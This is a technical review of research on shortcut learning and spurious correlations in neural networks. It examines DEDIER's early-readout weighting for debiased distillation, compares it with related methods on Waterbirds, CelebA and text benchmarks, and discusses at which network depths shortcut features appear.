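| Waterbirds, smaller α | 0.01 | 4 | 46 | 53 | 54 |

At the chosen Waterbirds setting, the head's confidence hardly affects the weight once the head has misclassified an image. An image misclassified by 50.5% to 49.5% already gets a weight of 24, and any margin above about 2 percentage points gives more than half the maximum weight. Only the MultiNLI setting leaves much room for confidence to make a difference.

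Tiwari and colleagues introduced the margin to make up for the low precision of the readout's errors, but with α = 0.05, an error with a margin of 0.9 counts only 12% more than one with a margin of 0.5. As the student improves during training, the head becomes less confident in its mistakes on conflicting pictures, but a fall in margin from 0.9 to 0.5 would lower their weights only from 53 to 48.

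Tiwari and colleagues' sensitivity test suggests that the weights don't need to vary with confidence, at least on Waterbirds. They distilled a student at eight combinations of α and β, and worst-group accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 90.8%. With β fixed at 4, it was 90.3% for α = 0.01, 90.3% for 0.05, 88.9% for 0.1, 90.8% for 0.2 and 89.5% for 0.5, with no trend. The run with α = 0.01 is almost a test of fixed weights, since nearly every misclassified image gets a weight between 46 and 55. It did slightly better than the run with α = 0.5, where confidence changes the weights a lot. These gaps are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, for which they report a standard deviation of 0.47 points.

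They read the same results as evidence that the method is robust to its settings. That is fair within the range they tried, with maximum weights from 20 to 90. But the results also leave one of the paper's two "key innovations" without much support. An earlier experiment raises a similar doubt. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues replaced each picture that their first network had misclassified with a random picture from the same group, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The mix of groups that received extra weight seemed to matter much more than the choice of pictures within each group.

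### Which groups gain weight

Tiwari and colleagues report the mean weight that DEDIER gave to each group. Multiplying each mean by the number of images in the group shows how the weighting shifted the student's training across groups. The Waterbirds rows below correct the paper's swapped labels.

| Group | Images | Share of images | Mean weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 3.2 | 34.6% |
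| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 10.6 | 34.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 39.07 | 22.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 49.03 | 8.5% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 1.97 | 32.7% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 1.28 | 19.9% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 7.75 | 41.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 19.52 | 6.3% |

The paper gives the number of blond men as 138, almost certainly a misprint for the 1,387 that Sagawa and colleagues report. Its four CelebA counts add up to 1,249 fewer than the 162,770 images in the training set, exactly the difference between 138 and 1,387.

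On Waterbirds, the conflicting pictures make up 5% of the images but receive about 31% of the weight, a large correction made without any background labels in the student's training set. The mean weights give a rough estimate of how often the head was wrong. If a misclassified picture typically gets a weight of about 50, the head misclassified nearly all the waterbirds over land, nearly 80% of the landbirds over water, 20% of the waterbirds over water and about 4.5% of the landbirds over land. Waterbirds over land would then make up about 10% of its errors, which fits the reported precision of 10 to 20% if "worst group" means that single group.

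Waterbirds, the rarer class, gain weight even when the shortcut points to the right answer. Waterbirds over water get more than three times the mean weight of landbirds over land, and waterbirds overall make up 23% of the images but get 43% of the weight. The likely cause is the same bias towards the more common class that the one-epoch readouts seemed to show.

On CelebA, this effect dominates. Blond people make up 15% of the images but get 47% of the weight, most of which goes to blond women, whose gender agrees with the shortcut. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images and get 6.3% of the weight. Non-blond women, whom Tiwari and colleagues class as a conflicting group, get a mean weight of only 1.97. As they say, the highest mean weight on each dataset goes to a group where the shortcut fails, but on CelebA the weighting mainly balances blond and non-blond images. The first network in *Just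 Train Twice* behaved similarly, with blond women appearing 5.4 times as often among its errors as in the training data.

Balancing the classes requires only class labels, not an early readout, so a student distilled with fixed class-balancing weights would be an informative baseline. The DEDIER paper doesn't include one. The omission matters more on CivilComments, where about 11% of the comments are toxic. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone gave about the same worst-group accuracy on that dataset as training with group labels.

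### Results against other methods

Two of the methods that Tiwari and colleagues compare with DEDIER also use a network's mistakes to find problem images. One is *Just Train Twice* (JTT), which trains a second network with extra copies of the images the first one misclassified and uses no teacher.

DeTT, the method of Lee and Lee, applies the same idea to distillation. It copies the teacher's last layer into the student and freezes it, then trains the remaining layers to reproduce the inputs to the teacher's last layer. Images that a separate, ordinarily trained network gets wrong count up to 50 times as much. Because the student's layers are narrower than the teacher's, DeTT adds a projector, a small set of extra layers that matches the sizes and stays in the finished student. DEDIER needs its extra head only during training, so it leaves the student's architecture unchanged, and it doesn't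 train a separate network to find the mistakes. SimKD, an earlier method, is DeTT without the extra weight on misclassified images.

The text tasks also have shortcuts. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, it must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups defined by gender, religion or ethnicity tend to accompany toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Worst-group training" is group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that needs group labels in training.

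| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.8 ± 3.57 | 44.1 ± 1.41 | 57.5 ± 5.23 | 14.1 ± 5.11 |
| JTT | 80.5 ± 0.53 | 77.8 ± 2.48 | 60.0 ± 2.06 | 25.2 ± 3.44 |
| Worst-group training | 81.1 ± 1.60 | 86.4 ± 1.27 | 77.3 ± 0.81 | 47.5 ± 1.33 |
| Plain distillation, λ = 1 | 84.9 ± 0.47 | 84.4 ± 1.15 | 74.0 ± 1.04 | 51.0 ± 1.39 |
| SimKD | 71.4 ± 2.15 | 89.0 ± 0.35 | 74.0 ± 2.25 | 64.1 ± 1.62 |
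| DeTT | 87.5 ± 1.25 | 89.5 ± 0.71 | 75.0 ± 2.56 | 77.9 ± 0.06 |
| DEDIER | 89.8 ± 0.47 | 89.6 ± 1.67 | 78.3 ± 0.80 | 78.9 ± 0.28 |
| Teacher | 91.4 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 77.7 |

DEDIER has the highest worst-group accuracy of any student on all four datasets, but most of its gain over ordinary training comes from the teacher. On Waterbirds, plain distillation with no special weights raises the student's worst-group accuracy from 33.8% to 84.9%, and DEDIER adds 4.9 points. On CelebA, plain distillation raises it from 44.1% to 84.4%, and DEDIER adds 5.2 points.

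Lee and Lee also tested a method very close to DEDIER that isn't in DEDIER's results. They used plain distillation with λ = 1 and gave extra weight to the images that a separate ordinary network had misclassified. This student scored 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. DEDIER scored 3.5 points higher on Waterbirds, which is more than either method's standard deviation, but only half a point higher on CelebA, which is much less than the standard deviations. So the best evidence that early readouts improve on final-layer errors comes from Waterbirds alone.

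Even there, the scores aren't directly comparable, because the rival methods' scores come from Lee and Lee's experiments and DEDIER uses a different teacher network. Lee and Lee's teachers scored 90.8% on Waterbirds, 90.7% on CelebA, 78.9% on CivilComments and 78.8% on MultiNLI. Lee and Lee also trained for up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds, while DEDIER's students trained for 100. Comparing each student with its own teacher is therefore useful. On Waterbirds, DEDIER's student is 1.6 points below its teacher, and DeTT's is 3.3 points below.

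On Waterbirds, Lee and Lee also attached the projector and a teacher-sized last layer to the ordinarily trained network, so that all the students would be about the same size. This complicates the comparison, because a plain ResNet-18 without them scored 18.6% instead of 33.8%. Plain distillation was almost unaffected, at 84.7% instead of 84.9%.

DeTT's score on MultiNLI is also uncertain. Lee and Lee report a worst-group accuracy of 70.2% and an average of 74.8%, whereas the DEDIER paper gives 77.9% and 78.9%. Both papers give the same standard deviations, so the higher figures don't appear to come from new runs. DEDIER's lead over DeTT in worst-group accuracy is either 1.0 or 8.7 points, depending on which paper is right.

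The other MultiNLI baselines look undertrained. DistilBERT averaged only 50.7% after ordinary training on this three-class task, yet the same architecture reached 80.1% with DEDIER. Liu and colleagues report an average of 82.4% for the larger BERT after ordinary training. Heavy reliance on negation words would lower accuracy on the small groups, but it would not bring the average down to 50.7% when the test and training sets have the same mix of groups. The jump from 51.0% to 78.9% over plain distillation is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts.

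DEDIER's student had higher worst-group accuracy than its teacher, by 1.6 points on CivilComments and 1.2 points on MultiNLI. This is possible because the weights focus the student's training more on images and texts that the teacher's outputs don't distinguish from the rest. The weighting also reduced average accuracy on CivilComments, where DEDIER's 84.4% was the lowest of the five distilled students.

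Tiwari and colleagues say that DEDIER also beats the other distillation methods on average accuracy on three of the four datasets. Their figures support this for two, Waterbirds (92.1%) and MultiNLI (80.1%). On CelebA, DEDIER averages 93.2%, which is lower than plain distillation with λ = 1 (93.7%) or λ = 0.5 (95.6%).

The Waterbirds results by group are the clearest evidence that the student stopped relying on the background. With the paper's labels corrected, DEDIER's student correctly classified 94.1% of landbirds over land and 92.1% over water, and 89.8% of waterbirds over water and 90.6% over land. The background therefore changed accuracy by 2 points for landbirds and less than 1 point for waterbirds, compared with 18 and 7.5 points for SimKD. DEDIER's worst group was waterbirds over water, where relying on the background would help. Accuracy was still 2 to 4 points higher for landbirds,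 the common class, than for waterbirds, the rare class.

### Updating the weights during training

Tiwari and colleagues credit the gains to updating the weights every epoch, so that the weights follow the student as it changes. JTT and DeTT use lists of mistakes fixed in advance. The DEDIER paper doesn't test setting the weights once from the same early readout and keeping them fixed, so its results can't separate the benefit of updating the weights from the benefit of reading an early layer.

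An experiment in *Just Train Twice* at first seems to conflict with this. Liu and colleagues modified JTT to rebuild its list of mistakes during training, using the errors of the network being trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they rebuilt the list every 10 epochs and 72.1% when they rebuilt it every 20, well below the 86.7% with the fixed list. It recovered to 86.8% with rebuilding every 30 epochs and 88.6% with every 50. They retuned the other settings for each interval.

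The two results are compatible if they differ because the mistakes come from different parts of the network. Liu and colleagues used the network's final predictions, which change as soon as the extra weight takes effect. Once the network classifies the conflicting pictures correctly, they lose their extra weight, and the network can drift back to the shortcut. DEDIER's head reads an early layer and keeps misclassifying those pictures, so their weights stay high. On this explanation, the weights work well because they change very little, which is nearly the opposite of what Tiwari and colleagues propose. Distilling with fixed weights from the first few readouts would test this explanation.

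Early readouts have a practical advantage over JTT, which has to stop training its first network at the right time. A network that trains for too long fits its training images perfectly and makes no mistakes for JTT to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. DEDIER avoids this choice, but it has to train a head after every epoch and has its own settings to tune.

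### What "without group labels" means

DEDIER's full procedure uses group labels in two places, although Tiwari and colleagues describe the method as working without them. The student's training loss does not need group labels, such as the background in a picture of a bird or the gender of a person.

The teacher is a network trained by the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which requires a group label for every training image. The DEDIER paper's main table nevertheless marks the teacher as needing no annotation, while Lee and Lee's table marks theirs as needing it. The student benefits from those labels through the teacher's outputs. This setup suits a case that Lee and Lee describe, where the labels were available when someone trained the teacher but aren't during distillation, for example because of privacy. It doesn't help someone who has never had labels for the shortcut.

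Whether DEDIER would work with a teacher trained without group labels is an open question. Lee and Lee tested other distillation methods with a teacher trained by JTT, which needs group labels only for the validation set. On Waterbirds the teacher's worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, but its students reached only 73.6% with plain distillation and 77.0% with DeTT. A student trained by JTT without a teacher reached 80.5%. On CelebA the three students were within about two points of one another.

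Lee and Lee suggest overfitting as the cause on Waterbirds. Their JTT teacher classified every training image correctly, and so did the student that DeTT produced from it. Such a teacher gives the student little information beyond the labels. Teachers trained by the method of Sagawa and colleagues usually avoid this problem, because the method works only with strong regularisation or early stopping, which keeps the network from fitting its training set perfectly. With standard regularisation, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of only 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where it did no better than ordinary training.

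DEDIER also needs group labels on the validation set, because Tiwari and colleagues use worst-group validation accuracy to choose α, β, the head's position, the learning rate and the weight decay, and to decide when to stop training. A full search over their ranges would cover 720 combinations. On Waterbirds, each group of waterbirds in the validation set has only 133 images, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 0.75 points.

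This choice can matter a lot for other methods. When Liu and colleagues tuned *Just Train Twice* (JTT) for average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. DEDIER would probably lose less, because its teacher already deals with much of the problem and its results hardly changed with α and β. But its learning rate, weight decay and stopping time also depend on the validation group labels, and the paper doesn't test a version tuned without them. The labelled set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number.

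Lee and Lee distilled without any group labels beyond those used to train the teacher. They trained DeTT's students on ImageNet photographs instead of the biased dataset, without labels or extra weight on any image. The students' worst-group accuracy was 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA. Both scores are lower than DEDIER's, but they support the explanation of why students become biased. When the images don't pair birds with backgrounds, imitating the teacher no longer rewards the student for using the background.

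### Distilling within a single network

The later *Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, WACV 2025) uses a network's deep layers to teach its shallow ones, so it needs no separate teacher. It also needs no group labels for the training images. Like DEDIER, it attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer, here at the end of stage 2 of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, but it doesn't use the classifier's mistakes to weight images.

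The network first trains for a few epochs, with both its final output and the extra classifier learning the labels. Debiasify then clusters the training images of each class by their early-layer features, using a standard algorithm. On Waterbirds, this gives eight clusters per class. Images in the same cluster are expected to share something other than the label, such as the background. An added loss pulls the early-layer features of every cluster towards the last-stage features of the whole class. Giving waterbirds over land and waterbirds over water the same feature distribution should make the early layers less likely to encode the background. A third loss makes the predictions of the two classifiers agree.

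On Waterbirds, Bayasi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 87.76%, compared with 73.34% for ordinary training and 85.27% for a network trained with group labels. DEDIER reaches 89.8%, but its student learned from a teacher that had used group labels. Comparing the two results also means little because Bayasi and colleagues' worst-group accuracy for ordinary training is about 40 points higher than the one in the DEDIER paper, although both start with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The papers share no other test, because Bayasi and colleagues use other attributes in their main CelebA comparison, such as wavy hair and double chins.

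On Waterbirds, replacing the clusters with the true background labels raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, to 88.32%, so the clusters worked almost as well as knowing the shortcut. Without the cluster loss, worst-group accuracy was still 83.29%. About 10 of the 14 points gained over ordinary training therefore came from the rest of the procedure, mainly from training an extra early classifier and making it agree with the final one.

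Bayasi and colleagues criticise earlier methods for tuning on validation sets with group labels. They chose the setting that controls the number of clusters in their own method by grid search for each dataset, but did not say which validation score they used. Using two clusters per class instead of eight lowered worst-group accuracy to 85.41% on Waterbirds and from 78.69% to 72.06% on the double-chin task.

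## Whether shortcut features are confined to early layers

A shortcut that is available in an early layer may also persist in later ones. A network could detect the water behind a landbird after two blocks and still carry that signal through the other six. Tiwari and Shenoy assume that simple features become available near the input and then spread through the later layers. Whether early layers favour the shortcut over the core feature is therefore a separate question from whether later layers are free of it.

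### Moving the readout deeper

The most direct support for the view that shortcut features are in early layers comes from moving DEDIER's head. Tiwari and colleagues ran the full method on Waterbirds with the head at four depths. The student's worst-group accuracy fell as the head moved deeper and was lowest with the head after stage 4. This fits the one-epoch experiment, where linear readouts missed more of the minority group at earlier layers.

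They plot this trend only for Waterbirds. For the other datasets, they point to the positions selected by tuning. Tuning selected the earliest of three positions for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and the second earliest for MultiNLI. This is mild support, because if position made no difference, at least three of the four choices would land on the earliest position about one time in nine.

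The trend could also arise without the shortcut fading in later layers. Suppose a linear readout at stage 1 gives the background 3 points and the bird 1, while a linear readout at stage 4 gives the background 3 points and the bird 5. When the background and the bird point to different classes, the stage 1 readout is always wrong and the stage 4 readout is always right, because the evidence from the bird has grown while the background counts for as much as before.

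DEDIER also needs a readout that keeps making mistakes on images whose background conflicts with their label, and a head near the student's output would soon stop making them. Early readouts would therefore be better at flagging these images even if every layer encoded the background equally well.

Testing whether the background shortcut is confined to early layers requires a classifier that predicts the background at each depth, but DEDIER's readouts all predict the bird type. Tiwari and Shenoy's decodability curves for stacked digits and photographs are closer to such a test. In their ordinarily trained network, the simple feature, the digit, dominated the higher layers, so it was not confined to the early ones.

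### Prediction depth

Some shortcuts settle a network's answer much sooner than others. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured this with *prediction depth*, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur had proposed in 2021 as a gauge of how hard a network finds an example. The procedure starts by storing every layer's output for a subset of the training pictures. For a new picture, it finds the nearest neighbours among the stored outputs at each layer and takes a vote of their labels as that layer's prediction. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the prediction at layer *k*, the prediction depth of picture *x* is

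the smallest *k* for which *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) at every later layer *i*.

If the neighbours of a landbird over water vote "waterbird" at layers 1 to 5 and "landbird" from layer 6 onwards, its prediction depth is 6. If they vote "waterbird" at every layer, its depth is 1, even though the answer is wrong. A low depth therefore means that the network settled on an answer in an early layer, whether or not the answer is correct. In two-class tasks, Murali and colleagues treat votes close to 50% as invalid, so some pictures have no defined depth while the network is still learning.

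They used the mean depth over a dataset to measure its difficulty, and asked whether a shortcut's difficulty determines whether it does harm. Each training image stacked two pictures, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below, and each half predicted the label perfectly. After training a ResNet-18, they replaced the top half of each test image with zeros and measured accuracy with only the core feature left, where chance is 50%.

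| Core feature (mean depth) | Shortcut (mean depth) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | 98.95 ± 0.30 |
| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 50.75 ± 2.96 |
| Japanese character, KMNIST (5) | CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | 98.30 ± 1.08 |
| Japanese character, KMNIST (5) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 50.48 ± 2.64 |
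| MNIST digit (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | 99.5 ± 0.66 |
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Japanese character with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78 ± 20.03 |

The network did almost perfectly without the shortcut when the shortcut was harder than the core feature, but when it was easier, accuracy fell to chance in two of the three pairings. Accuracy in the third pairing, with the white patch, varied widely across its four runs, so some of those networks must have learned the digit fairly well.

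Murali and colleagues conclude that only shortcuts easier than the core feature are harmful. They formally define a shortcut as harmful to a given network if breaking its link to the label would make the label harder for that network to predict. The same shortcut can be harmless to a different network. In their example, a white patch sits in the left or right corner of the image depending on the class. A fully connected network can learn the patch's location, but a network that processes small pieces of the image separately and pools them without regard to position cannot.

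The depths in the table probably come from VGG16, an older convolutional network. Murali and colleagues report nearly the same values for VGG16 in a later experiment, with a mean depth of 1.06 for Japanese characters with a patch and 5.25 for the same characters without one. Difficulty depends on the network, so ResNet-18 might order some of these datasets differently. The order is unlikely to change for depths as far apart as 2.2 and 6.8, but the patch and the digit are only 1.1 layers apart, and that pair also gave the unstable result.

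Shortcuts in medical images lay at quite different depths. Two of the chest X-ray datasets drew most or all of their diseased and healthy patients from different collections, so any trace of the source predicted the diagnosis. In DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, predictions on both datasets peaked at a depth of 1 to 4. In another dataset, the task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat that condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray. The network separated diseased from healthy patients much better when the diseased ones had a drain (an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) than when they did not (0.74).

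The drain was a shortcut easier than the core feature, but it was not confined to the layers near the input. The mean prediction depth was 53.4 on a set where every diseased patient had a drain and 75.3 on a set where none did, with the same healthy patients in both. The network settled on its predictions about 22 layers sooner with the drain, but it still needed more than two-fifths of its layers on average.

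The definition of prediction depth also counts against confinement to early layers. A picture with a depth of 2 gets the same answer at layer 2 and at every layer above it. If the picture is aligned, the core feature might have taken over in a higher layer and happened to agree. If the picture is conflicting and the network gets it wrong all the way to the top, the shortcut probably still decides the answer there.

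### Where tuning placed the heads

Both methods use validation data to choose where to place the head. The block counts in the table include both the ResNet-18 blocks below each head and the blocks in the head itself. The network's own prediction comes after eight blocks.

| Method and dataset | Head after stage | Blocks below the head | Blocks in the head | Blocks before the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
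| DEDIER, Waterbirds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DEDIER, CelebA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SIFER, NICO | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SIFER, CelebA | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| SIFER, BAR, tuned on test-set pictures | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| SIFER, BAR, tuned on held-out training pictures | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| SIFER, ImageNet-9 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

SIFER's head size almost certainly counts blocks. Tiwari and Shenoy describe a head with the structure of ResNet's basic block and "varying depth", and they searched every size from 1 to 9. Each block has two convolutions, so if the size counted convolutions, the odd sizes would not make whole blocks. Even if it did count convolutions, the ImageNet-9 readout would come after eight blocks, the same number as the network's own output.

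DEDIER's image heads and SIFER's head on NICO fit the idea of an early readout well, but the others fit it less well. On ImageNet-9, SIFER's forgetting step updates six of the network's eight blocks, so the "lower layers" it changes are most of the network.

The tuned position of the head also doesn't reliably show where a shortcut lies, because the search picks whichever setting gives the best validation score. The shortcut in ImageNet-9 is texture, a standard example of a simple feature, yet the head for that dataset is the deepest of all. The ImageNet-9 validation images include none where texture conflicts with the label, so the search favored any setting that improved ordinary accuracy, regardless of where texture was represented.

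CelebA allows a more direct comparison because both methods tuned a ResNet-18 on it. DEDIER's search selected stage 1 with a one-block head, and SIFER's selected stage 2 with a two-block head. Since gender is the shortcut for both, the difference most likely comes from what each method requires of its head. DEDIER requires a readout that makes useful mistakes, while SIFER requires one that can find the features worth erasing. Neither search included a position after stage 4, so neither could have shown whether a head there works best.

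### Linear classifiers on fully trained networks

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, found that a classifier reading an intermediate layer can cope better than one reading the last layer when the shortcut fails. (OOD, or "out of distribution", refers to test data that differ from the training data.) They took publicly available networks already trained on each dataset, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output. If early layers mostly carried the shortcut and late layers the core feature, the classifier reading the last layer should have coped best.

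In the "zero-shot" setting, the new classifiers learned only from the biased images used to train the network. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50, with *Just Train Twice* for comparison.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| New classifier on the last layer | 79.4 | 56.0 |
| New classifier on the best earlier layer | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.0 ± 1.1 |
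| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7 | 81.1 |

A linear classifier on an earlier layer matched a method that trains a second network from scratch. On Waterbirds, Uselis and Oh report 86.7% for layer 7 and 79.4% for layer 8, the last layer before the network's own classifier. On CelebA, they report 80.6% for layer 5. These figures differ from the best-layer results in the table by about as much as repeated runs differ from each other.

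The appendix describes ResNet-50 as eight components: the opening convolution, a normalisation step, a pooling step, the four stages, and a final step that averages each channel over the picture. If the layer numbers follow that list, layer 5 is the end of stage 2 and layer 7 is the end of stage 4. On Waterbirds, layer 7 would then come after every block, so the 7-point gain would come from reading the features before the averaging instead of after it, which would be weak evidence about depth. The CelebA result would be much stronger evidence, because a classifier there would do about 25 points better after two stages than after all four.

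Uselis and Oh also fitted classifiers to held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, these classifiers scored 94.0% on layer 7 and 93.9% on layer 8, the last layer. Layer 8 evidently represents the birds as well as layer 7 does. The two layers differ in which feature a classifier learns when its training pictures are biased. The network's own output layer is also trained on biased pictures.

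"Zero-shot" describes only how the classifiers were fitted. Uselis and Oh used held-out images with group labels to choose the layer, learning rate and regularisation strength. Someone with only biased data would not know which layer to read. Choosing the best of several layers also raises the score slightly by chance, though chance can't explain a 26-point gap on CelebA.

To look for the cause, they divided the average distance between a group's test and training pictures by the average distance among its training pictures at each layer. A ratio of 1 means that the network represents new members of the group like the ones it was trained on. On CelebA, the ratio for minority groups was furthest from 1 at the last layer and much closer to 1 at intermediate layers.

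Memorisation would produce this pattern, and Uselis and Oh suggest it as a possible cause. A network that has memorised the 1,387 blond men in its training set can place them close to the blond women in its last layer without having learned a rule that works for other blond men. A new classifier fitted to that layer then makes almost no errors on its training pictures, so training does little to reduce its reliance on gender.

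### Early in training and early in the network

The one-epoch experiment and the zero-shot results both use nearly the same kind of linear classifier, trained for the task on biased images. After one epoch, the final layer did better on the minority group than the earlier layers, but in fully trained networks it did worse than the best earlier layer.

Training time is a plausible reason for the difference between the one-epoch and zero-shot results. After one epoch on Waterbirds, the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet would still hold much of what it had learned about birds, and the network would have had little chance to memorise the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. By the end of ordinary training, it has memorised them individually. If this explanation is right, the one-epoch result shows that the last layer starts out with useful bird features, and the zero-shot result shows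 the effect of further training on biased data.

Murali and colleagues followed prediction depth through training, which helps to separate when a feature is learned from the layer where it appears. In the DenseNet trained to detect collapsed lungs, peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88 were all visible after the first epoch. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, while the peak at layer 88 grew as images without a defined depth settled there. On the other datasets with shortcuts, a high peak in the initial layers was visible by the second epoch. The shortcuts in those datasets therefore appeared early in training and early in the network. But this finding is about particular datasets, and the collapsed-lung network also had a peak at layer 88 from the start.

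Training time can't be the whole explanation, because DEDIER's students kept the one-epoch pattern throughout training on Waterbirds. Their early readouts had the highest error rates on the conflicting groups, while their final outputs came to treat the groups almost equally. Those students learned from a debiased teacher, with extra weight on the images that the early readout misclassified. The last layer seems to pick up the shortcut when the training objective rewards it, and a long training run gives this more time to happen.

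Tiwari and colleagues found the most errors in the layers nearest the input, whereas Uselis and Oh single out layers in the middle of the network or close to the top. Both results would hold for the same network if worst-group accuracy rose from stage 1, peaked somewhere in the middle and fell again at the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements fit such a curve, since they found that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and that information about the core feature is lost mainly in the last blocks.

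To settle this, someone could train one network in the ordinary way and, after every epoch, fit separate linear classifiers for the bird and the background at every layer, with the same settings throughout. The bird classifiers would learn from pictures with balanced groups, so that they could not succeed by using the background.

### Background sounds at every depth

Shortcuts in sound recordings seem to be present throughout the network. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes sounds to be recognised, such as a cough, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, played 8 decibels more quietly. The networks had to learn each new class from one or five labelled examples. They were then tested on new recordings that had either the same backgrounds as the labelled examples of their class or different backgrounds that could also occur with other classes. The difference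 in accuracy between the two tests measures how much a method depends on the background.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues also measured this difference stage by stage in Conv64F and the deeper ResNet-12, and found it from the first block onwards. They conclude that the networks encode background correlations throughout. The measurements rule out a shortcut confined to the final layers and are hard to reconcile with one confined to the early layers.

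However, a gap at the first block is not very surprising. A background sound is added to the whole recording, so comparing raw recordings would probably show a gap too. Using the raw input as a baseline would show how much of the gap at the first block comes from the network.

Replacing Conv64F with the deeper ResNet-12 did not reliably reduce the gap. With five labelled examples per class, the gap went from 10.8 points to 10.5 for a standard method that compares each recording with the average of each class. It rose from 5.5 to 13.4 for R2D2, which fits a small regression to the labelled examples, and fell from 7.9 to 5.7 for DN4, which compares local parts of the recordings instead of whole ones.

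How much of a shortcut a layer appears to contain also depends on the classifier used to read it. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that adding a background mostly shortened a network's feature vectors and left their direction nearly unchanged, at least in the shallower network. Classifiers that use ordinary distances treat the shortening as a difference in class, while those that compare only directions mostly ignore it. On the same frozen features from CLAP, a large pretrained audio model, the gap was 8.3 points for the class-average method and 1.8 points for one that passes labels between similar recordings. A large gap at some depth therefore doesn't by itself show that the shortcut is there.

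### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA is the hardest test of the early-layer account because its shortcut, gender, looks more complex than its core feature, hair colour. A small patch of an image can show that someone's hair is blond, but recognising gender probably means combining evidence from several parts of the image. If more complex features became readable in later layers, hair colour would be readable before gender, and an early readout would be the wrong place to look for the shortcut.

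The decodability results of Tiwari and Shenoy are partly consistent with this. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, gender was easier to decode than hair colour. SIFER reversed that order and made gender harder to decode, particularly in the upper layers, although its forgetting step updates only stages 1 and 2 on CelebA. If those stages had already fully represented gender, its decodability should have dropped at least as much there. The larger drop in the upper layers suggests that they build their representation of gender from features in the lower stages.

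The comparison between the two features is less certain than the change SIFER made. Annotators probably disagree more often about hair than about gender, because "blond" is a matter of degree while gender is a fairly clear-cut label in this dataset. This label noise would lower the accuracy of any hair classifier, however well the layer represents hair colour. The baselines also differ, because guessing the more common answer is right more often for hair colour than for gender.

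The reversed order best fits the results of Uselis and Oh. On CelebA, a classifier on layer 5 did far better than one on the last layer, while on Waterbirds the best reported layer was 7. On this account, hair colour is readable by the middle of the network, before gender becomes dominant, whereas recognising a bird takes more layers. This would explain why the best layer differs between datasets, but two datasets are not enough to establish it.

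DEDIER's success on CelebA with a stage 1 head does not show that stage 1 contains much information about gender. The extra weight mainly balanced blond and non-blond people, and a readout could produce such weights without much gender information. SIFER's large gain on blond men came with a two-block head after stage 2, so its readout followed six blocks, four in the network and two in the head. That is enough computation to find a fairly complex feature.

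CelebA is also a difficult case for the rule of Murali and colleagues that only easier shortcuts do harm. Networks trained in the ordinary way rely on gender, as their low worst-group accuracy shows. By their rule, gender must be easier than hair colour for these networks, however abstract it seems to a person. That is possible, because the networks start from ImageNet weights and may already have features that separate men from women. But gender might instead do harm because very few men in the training set are blond. A network can then classify nearly all the men correctly by gender alone and memorise the exceptions, even if hair colour is no harder to detect. Measuring the prediction depth of gender and of hair colour in the same network would show which explanation is right.

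## Whether shortcuts are cheaper to compute

Networks trained on CelebA rely on gender, even though it looks like a more complex feature than hair colour. Whether that makes gender the "cheaper" feature depends on the measure, because researchers use "simple" and "cheap" for at least four different quantities.

| Meaning | What it counts | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Few layers | layers a network runs before the feature is readable | the same kind of classifier at each depth |
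| Small readout | size of the classifier needed to recover the feature from one layer | linear against larger classifiers |
| Short description | bits needed to specify a rule that uses the feature | how many examples a network needs to learn it |
| Low rank | independent directions needed to represent the feature | rank of the layer's output, or of the part of the input that matters |

A feature can be simple by one measure and complex by another. The XOR of two inputs has a short description, but no linear readout can recover it from those inputs. A single layer with one detector per pattern can recognise any of a thousand arbitrary watermarks, but a description of that feature has to list every pattern.

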